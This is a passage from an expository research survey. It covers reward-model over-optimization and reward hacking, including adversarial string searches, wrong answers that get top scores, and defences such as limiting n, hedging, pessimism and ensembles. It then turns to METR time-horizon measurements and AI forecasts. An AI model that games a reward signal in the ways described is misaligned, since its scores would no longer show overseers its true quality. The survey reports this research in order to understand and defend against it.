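In the example, this divergence is 11.5 for scores above 1,000 and 18.4 for scores above a million, so targeting rarer answers no longer reduces it. The paper proves that limiting this divergence also limits the average score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In its experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on a reward model, the scores agreed better with the true reward than under a KL penalty.

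Kwa and colleagues also checked for heavy-tailed scores in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha (7 billion parameters) and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or parts of words). Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

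They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, using a method designed to attack language models. The best string they found was so unlikely that making it 1% of the output would require a KL divergence of more than 13, the same as picking the best of about 1.7 million answers. That change would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

These results suggest that the loophole was not practical to exploit in those two reward models. But 30,000 samples cannot rule out a rarer fault, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. The results also describe the distribution of scores rather than errors, although heavy-tailed errors would usually make the scores heavy-tailed too.

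### Why light-tailed scores don't prevent over-optimization

Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and true rewards have no upper limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the average true reward fall. The reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails than the open models, but Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that the errors depended on the true reward. Such dependence can fill the top scores with bad answers even if all the noise is normally distributed.

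In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a reward model ranked a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem first out of 1,000 answers. The problem was to find the difference between Raymond's and David's laundry, given that Sarah does 400 pounds, which is four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond. The long, orderly answer used half of David's amount for Raymond instead of half of Sarah's, so its result was 50 pounds instead of 100. The same reward model ranked a short, correct answer to another problem 976th out of 1,000.

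A similar bias affects reward models that judge each step of a solution separately. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such model recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. The paper attributes this to the training data. In one widely used dataset, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the full solutions are. Even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps, so a model trained on individual steps has relatively few mistakes to learn from.

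Accepting wrong answers does more lasting damage than rejecting right ones. Suppose a judge only says yes or no, accepts every correct answer, and wrongly accepts a share $\alpha$ of incorrect ones. If a share $p$ of all answers are correct and best-of-n picks at random from the accepted answers, its accuracy for large n approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

If 20% of answers are correct and a judge accepts 10% of the wrong ones, accuracy can never exceed 71%. A judge that rejects half the correct answers but never accepts a wrong one reaches more than 99% accuracy by n = 64. Accepting wrong answers therefore explains why accuracy has a ceiling. Accuracy falls only if the scores are more detailed than yes or no and wrong answers are overrepresented among the very highest scores.

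### Do errors among the best answers matter most?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that over-optimization comes mainly from errors in ranking the best answers. In their theory, an answer's true reward is its percentile among the base model's answers, and the reward model may rank the answers in the wrong order. Reinforcement learning then weights the answer at score percentile $u$ by $e^{u/\beta}$, so the top percentiles count most.

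With $\beta=0.1$, the KL divergence is 1.3, about the same as for best-of-9. If the ranking is perfect, the trained model's answers are on average at the 90th percentile. Reversing the order of the best 10% of answers lowers the average to the 89th percentile. Reversing the order of the worst 10% has about 1/8,000 as much effect.

This shows that errors among the highest *scores* dominate, but not that the main danger is confusing excellent answers with merely good ones. If the reward model only reverses the order of the best 10%, even unlimited optimization leaves the average answer at the 90th percentile, far better than the base model's average. The result can be much worse only if answers from lower down get top scores. The theory gives all answers of the same quality the same score, so it cannot represent a case where a few bad answers get high scores while most equally bad ones do not.

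Their experiments give more direct evidence. The researchers scored answers with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question, a smaller model checked which criteria an answer met, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met. To refine a rubric, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two answers and asked it to turn their differences into new criteria. For one medical question, two excellent answers tied until the refined rubric required a mention of urgent imaging.

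They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with these rubrics. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of a stronger version of the same model, and how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's choice between two answers:

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Wins, health | Wins, finance | Agreement on strong answers | Agreement on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
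| None | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One excellent pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four excellent and varied pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Ties between answers counted as disagreements, so the figures below 50% do not mean that the rubrics were worse than chance.

The fairest test of the theory compares one good pair with one excellent pair, because both involve the same amount of refinement. Using the excellent pair raised the win rate by about 4 percentage points in health and 3 in finance, and it improved agreement on strong answers but not on weak ones. This supports the argument that accuracy on strong answers matters. But that accuracy doesn't fully explain the results, because varied pairs gave the best training results despite slightly lower agreement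 on strong answers than the other four excellent pairs.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could inflate the gains. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts, scores also rose from 0.30 with the original rubrics to 0.35 with the best ones. In longer training runs, performance with the original rubrics peaked early and fell quickly, while performance with the best rubrics fell only late. Refining the rubrics therefore delayed over-optimization but did not eliminate it.

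### How often the top of the ranking is bad

Gui and colleagues examined the top of the ranking directly, using a public dataset from 2024. The dataset has 32 answers per question, with known correctness, for five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested 13 reward models on each task, giving 65 task-model pairs.

The four top-scoring answers out of 32 were less accurate than the average of all 32 in only six pairs, all of them on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. For one of these six reward models, the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer out of n peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. For three others, picking an answer at random was more accurate than picking the highest-scoring one at any n above 1. Their losses at n = 32 were 17.1, 16.5 and 7.6 points. The last of these came from a reward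 model with 340 billion parameters, so large models can have this problem too. The losses for the remaining two were less certain.

The other 59 pairs are reassuring only for small n. The top eighth of the answers is not a very extreme tail, and a reward model that works for 32 answers may fail for 1,000, or when reinforcement learning produces answers unlike any in the dataset. These results therefore don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, whose language models kept changing during training.

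In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of many mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer in the normal format, none showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as the number of answers considered (n) rose to 256. When one of them was given only the answers, its accuracy on the harder problem set peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 percentage points. There was no clear decline when the researchers hid the question but kept the normal conversation format, so the unfamiliar format may have reduced accuracy more than the missing question did.

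Gui and colleagues also tested whether checking the top scores could predict where limiting n would help. For each of the 65 pairs, they split the questions in half, chose a limit using one half and measured its effect on the other, then swapped the halves. The limit clearly helped in nine of the 130 tests, eight of them on MBPP+.

The AUC measures how well each check predicted whether the limit would help. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the limit helped gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case where it did not. The tail check had an AUC of 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy over all pairs of answers had 0.972, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reward models that ranked the highest-scoring answers badly in this dataset usually ranked ordinary answers badly too, so a separate tail check added little.

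The tail check can still be useful, because in simulations a reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still fail at large n. Such cases seem to have been rare in this dataset, but it has only nine positive cases, nearly all from one task, so it is hard to know how common they are elsewhere. Using the spread of the scores without knowing which answers were correct did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.355.

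### Using the same scores more cautiously

The simplest defence is to limit n. The limits that Gui and colleagues chose raised accuracy over a fixed n = 32 by an average of 0.9 percentage points across the 65 pairs, and by 9.2 points in the six pairs with a bad top end. Choosing a limit requires a set of answers whose true quality is known. A limit can stop answers from getting worse as n grows, but it cannot do better than best-of-n at its best n.

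Hedged selection sometimes picks an answer other than the top-scoring one. In soft best-of-n, answer $i$, with score $r_i$, is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$. At $\lambda=0$ the choice is random, while a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the best $\lambda$. This method also requires some answers with known true reward. It increases $\lambda$ until higher scores no longer go with higher true reward among the answers it selects.

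One test of hedging used 60,000 answers to one prompt and an artificial true reward. This reward matched the reward model's score except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, hedging gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. In a more realistic test, with small reward models trained on another model's preferences, hedging kept the true reward near its peak instead of letting it fall.

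A limit on n would probably have prevented much of the same loss. Gui and colleagues compared their limits with a similar soft method that used ranks. On average, their limits gained 0.9 percentage points over n = 32 and the rank method gained 0.7, while both gained about 9.2 points in the six bad cases. Neither defence can separate a good answer from a bad one with the same score.

### Changing the scores

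Pessimism lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network tends to make larger errors on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the network's error from the reward model's score. This requires no labels of true quality.

The researchers trained the small network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on two harder tasks. These are the accuracies:

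| Task | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With pessimism, best n | With pessimism, n = 512 | Familiarity alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, pessimism raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points, but choosing a better n would have achieved most of that gain, since the improvement over the reward model at its best n was 3.3 points. On the harder tasks at n = 512, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave better results.

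Pessimism, which favors familiar answers, works well when mistakes look unusual. But on a problem where nearly every answer makes the same mistake, the correct one may be the most unfamiliar. This method could therefore discard the rare correct answer that sampling many answers was meant to find.

Ensembles use several reward models and take their average or lowest score. If $k$ models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between each pair, the variance of the average error is

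$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical error by 23%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. Taking the lowest score helps if at least one model gives the faulty output a low score. Neither method helps much if all the models learned to favour long answers from the same data. Gui and colleagues cite a 2023 study whose title concludes that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

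New training data can correct errors that all the reward models share. Agrawal and colleagues retrained step-by-step reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect next steps for the same partial solution. They created convincing wrong steps without new human labels by taking later steps from the same solution and placing them too early. This increased the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000. On one benchmark, the reward model accepted 47% of wrong steps, down from 69%, and best-of-n accuracy improved by up to 33%.

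The reward model also has to learn the right distinction from the new examples. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 answers from stronger models to an ordinary reward model's training data did not help it guide the weaker language model. The reward model may have learned to recognise the stronger models' style instead of the quality of their answers. Their rubrics made better use of such answers, because each criterion had to describe something relevant to the question.

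Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes, so that the reward model learns from the answers it currently has to judge. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the true reward. If this formula held without limit, using $k$ rounds would multiply the highest attainable true reward by $k$. They expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short, and they did not test how many rounds would still help.

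## How far can AI capability measurements be extended beyond the tested tasks?

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite for measuring AI models. By February, METR (2026) reported that the best models had nearly saturated the suite, leaving too few tasks that they could not do. Any claim about how such a model performs on longer tasks is therefore an extrapolation. It assumes that the model's success rate keeps falling with task length as it does within the suite. Forecasts for next year's models extrapolate over time, assuming that capabilities will keep growing at their past rate.

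### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. To find a task's length, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in 2 hours and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. If nobody has attempted or finished the task, a researcher usually estimates its length. Each AI model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

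$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the formula gives one half. Setting it to 80% gives the 80% horizon,

$$t_{80}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.6$, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

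A horizon of 12 hours means that the AI can replace 12 hours of human labour with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). The AI itself usually works much faster. Its success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help with only some of its failures.

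### A level beyond the longest tasks

The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people 8 hours or more. METR had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours.

A model's failures set the upper limit on its estimated horizon, so the estimate becomes unstable when few failures remain. Suppose a test consists of 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and $\beta$ is known to be 0.6. A model that solves 10 of them has an estimated horizon of 16 hours, and one that solves 11 has a horizon of 22 hours. Solving 18 gives about 620 hours, and solving 19 gives about 2,200. If the model solves all 20, a longer horizon always fits the results better, so the estimate has no upper limit.

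This is why the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so lopsided. The estimate is 12 hours, and the interval runs from 5.3 hours, a bit less than half the estimate, to 66 hours, more than five times the estimate. METR gets these intervals by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

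The shape of the curve adds to the uncertainty. In a March 2026 analysis, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This made the model's record better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible. To accommodate them, the fit chooses a shallower curve, which also falls more slowly on long tasks. Slopes of about 0.6 and 0.95 reproduce METR's two results, and they give these chances of success:

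| Task length | Real results (horizon 12 hours) | Easy failures removed (horizon 9 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 9% |

The curves nearly agree for 8-hour tasks, and the suite still has some tasks of that length. It has no 100-hour tasks, and there one curve gives more than twice the chance of success that the other does. The difference comes from tasks that take a person a few minutes.

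METR also tried curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted its results from the others. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted them best. That is a good reason to prefer this curve within the suite, but the left-out tasks cover the same range of lengths as the rest, so the test can't show which curve is right at 100 hours.

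A few tasks can affect a horizon estimate more than the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7, but changes most other models' horizons by only 5–10%. The drop comes almost entirely from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which involve machine learning research. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does especially well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so leaked answers are a less likely explanation. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

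METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's capability quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. METR concluded that the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but without an upper limit, they could not rule out a larger one. A small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported METR's conclusion.

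### Errors in the lengths of the tasks

The horizon is only as accurate as the task lengths, and these are rough. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. Because of regression to the mean, the tasks labeled as longest are probably shorter than their labels indicate.

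Errors in estimated task lengths can make a model seem able to do much longer tasks than it has actually solved. Suppose the true lengths in a task suite have a median of 1 hour, about two-thirds of them are within a factor of 4.5 of that median, and researchers' estimates have the errors that METR found. If lengths and errors are both normal on a logarithmic scale, a task estimated at 24 hours typically has a true length of about 8 hours, but a model that solves it gets credit for a 24-hour task.

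METR estimated in two ways how much noise in the task lengths inflates the horizons. Treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. The other method adds more noise to the lengths, measures how much the horizons rise, and extends that relationship backward to lengths with no noise. It suggests that the top models' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, although METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. For Opus 4.6, that means a horizon of about 8 hours, with a range from 5 to 12. This correction is itself an extrapolation, because nobody can observe the results with perfect task lengths.

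There is also an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but the people who failed would probably have needed longer, so hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. If this correction and METR's 30% reduction could simply be multiplied, the horizons would end up between 10% lower and 3% higher. But each correction is uncertain, and their similar size may be a coincidence.

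The task lengths could also all be wrong in the same direction, for example because the people METR hired were slower than typical experts. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours, even if we knew exactly which tasks it can solve. METR's stated interval does not include this kind of error.

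### Why the trend is steadier than the level

If every task length is too long by a factor of $k$, multiplying $h$ by $k$ leaves the success curve unchanged. Every model's horizon is then too long by the same factor, but the time it takes horizons to double does not change. This explains how ErnestScribbler could find that horizon levels were uncertain by a factor of 2.3 while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

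The argument fails if the error grows with task length. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them sooner and make the tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose horizons seem to have risen from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings, but a typical expert would need twice the labelled time for the long tasks. The true rise is then five doublings, and the doubling time is 20% shorter than it seems. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without further data from METR.

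Changing the tasks has a larger effect than changing their lengths. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it calculated the doubling time with both versions:

| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row understates the disagreement, because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR believes the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no fixed rule for choosing them.

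The choice of period matters even more. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 196 days, and 17-fold with one of 89 days. Some of the earlier growth may reflect the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, since a model needs little extra ability to cross it. The flat stretch can't explain the faster growth that followed, because the best models were already past 30 minutes by early 2025.

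### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's first trend, published in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months. It implied that sometime between 2027 and 2031, AI systems would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month. At that rate, the horizon should have grown from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to about 3 hours a year later. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the forecast. Growth was exponential, as METR had expected, but faster than the trend predicted.

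Forecasts of much faster progress have failed too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding some reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress sped up but without a very large jump.

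In January 2026, Cotra's median prediction for the best AI time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of that median within weeks. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and revised the guess to more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR considers measurements from the suite used for the forecast unreliable above 16 hours, so they can hardly show which guess was better.

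These are a few individual forecasts, and people are more likely to revisit the ones that went noticeably wrong. They do show that a trend can keep its general shape while its rate changes enough to move a forecast by years. The table extends Opus 4.6's horizon from February 2026 to a working month of 167 hours, using the ends of its interval and METR's three doubling times:

| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
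|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |
| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |

An error in the starting level shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount. If the level is wrong by a factor of $k$ and the doubling time is $D$, the shift is $D\log_2 k$. The factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis shifts the date by 1.2 doubling times, or about five months at a doubling time of 131 days. A starting level that is too uncertain to show what today's model can do may therefore still give a useful date if the doubling time is right. An error in the doubling time shifts the date by more the further ahead the forecast extends.

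The doubling time may also change. METR found that an exponential curve fit the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR sees no sign of a slowdown, but notes that a curve that later levels off looks exponential at first. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that several growth curves fit the data about equally well.

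Steady and accelerating trends are hard to tell apart from early data. Suppose one trend doubles every 7 months, while in another the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After 29 months, they differ by a factor of less than 2, well within the uncertainty for a single frontier model. After 70 months, the steady trend has grown about a thousandfold and the accelerating one has become infinite. The accelerating formula must fail before then, since no real quantity becomes infinite, but we could not tell when from the early data.

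Forecasters have also started to use other evidence. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect AI systems good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress gave even odds of this happening before 2029. A measured speed-up is more direct evidence about AI research than a horizon on software tasks, but this forecast depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range.

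### From tested tasks to other work

Longer tasks would extend the measurements, but only for work that resembles the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. In its earlier studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when they were scored on the whole result instead of by an automatic test. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A longer software task is a new magnitude in the terms used earlier for learned models, while a task that needs a different skill is a new combination.

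METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Models were still improving exponentially on some abilities, but they did worse where success depended on judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results can't be placed on the same curve as the software tasks, because they measure the quality of a judgment and not the length of task at which a model succeeds. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks relevant to speeding up AI research, where researchers must decide what to study as well as write code.

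The difference probably comes partly from training, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster recent progress on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration may not extend as fully to other areas. If so, a trend based on checkable tasks will overestimate progress on other tasks, even if it is accurate for checkable ones.

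METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 found a similar pattern within one model. The model solved software tasks that earlier models could not, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. In an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic said in a questionnaire and an interview. Evidence from inside a company can cover work that test suites do not, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

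AI models perform worse in tests of real office work than the leading benchmarks suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure, in hours, the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work. OpenAI and Google had published data on how well AI does their own staff's work. Naam compared the 80% horizons from this data, meaning the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, with the horizons on METR's scale predicted from the same models' Epoch index scores. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.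 Naam's other comparisons imply horizons of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes on Google's.

The large ratios depend partly on the choice of 80%. Critics of the comparison have pointed to impossible tasks, such as those that need information the AI does not have. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks are impossible for any AI, and the rest follow METR's curve with $\beta=0.6$. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, a model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. The impossible tasks therefore make the 80% horizon ten times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.8 times shorter. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

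The 80% horizon also depends on how it is defined. It can mean the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which its average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* notes that the two definitions agree at 50% but not at 80%, because the hardest tasks lower the average more than the easiest can raise it. For instance, if the log-odds of success vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 2, a model that succeeds 80% of the time on the typical task averages only about 70%. METR's figure should be closer to the horizon based on average success, because METR fits its curve directly to success rates, without a separate difficulty for each task. The post, however, describes the figure as roughly the horizon for typical tasks.

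Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that benchmark horizons do not carry over to everyday research work at high reliability, but poor evidence that the models are 30 or 40 times less capable than their scores suggest. Someone deciding whether to leave an AI unsupervised needs to know its success rate on their own tasks, including impossible ones, but measuring how fast the models' abilities are growing requires tasks that a good enough model could finish.
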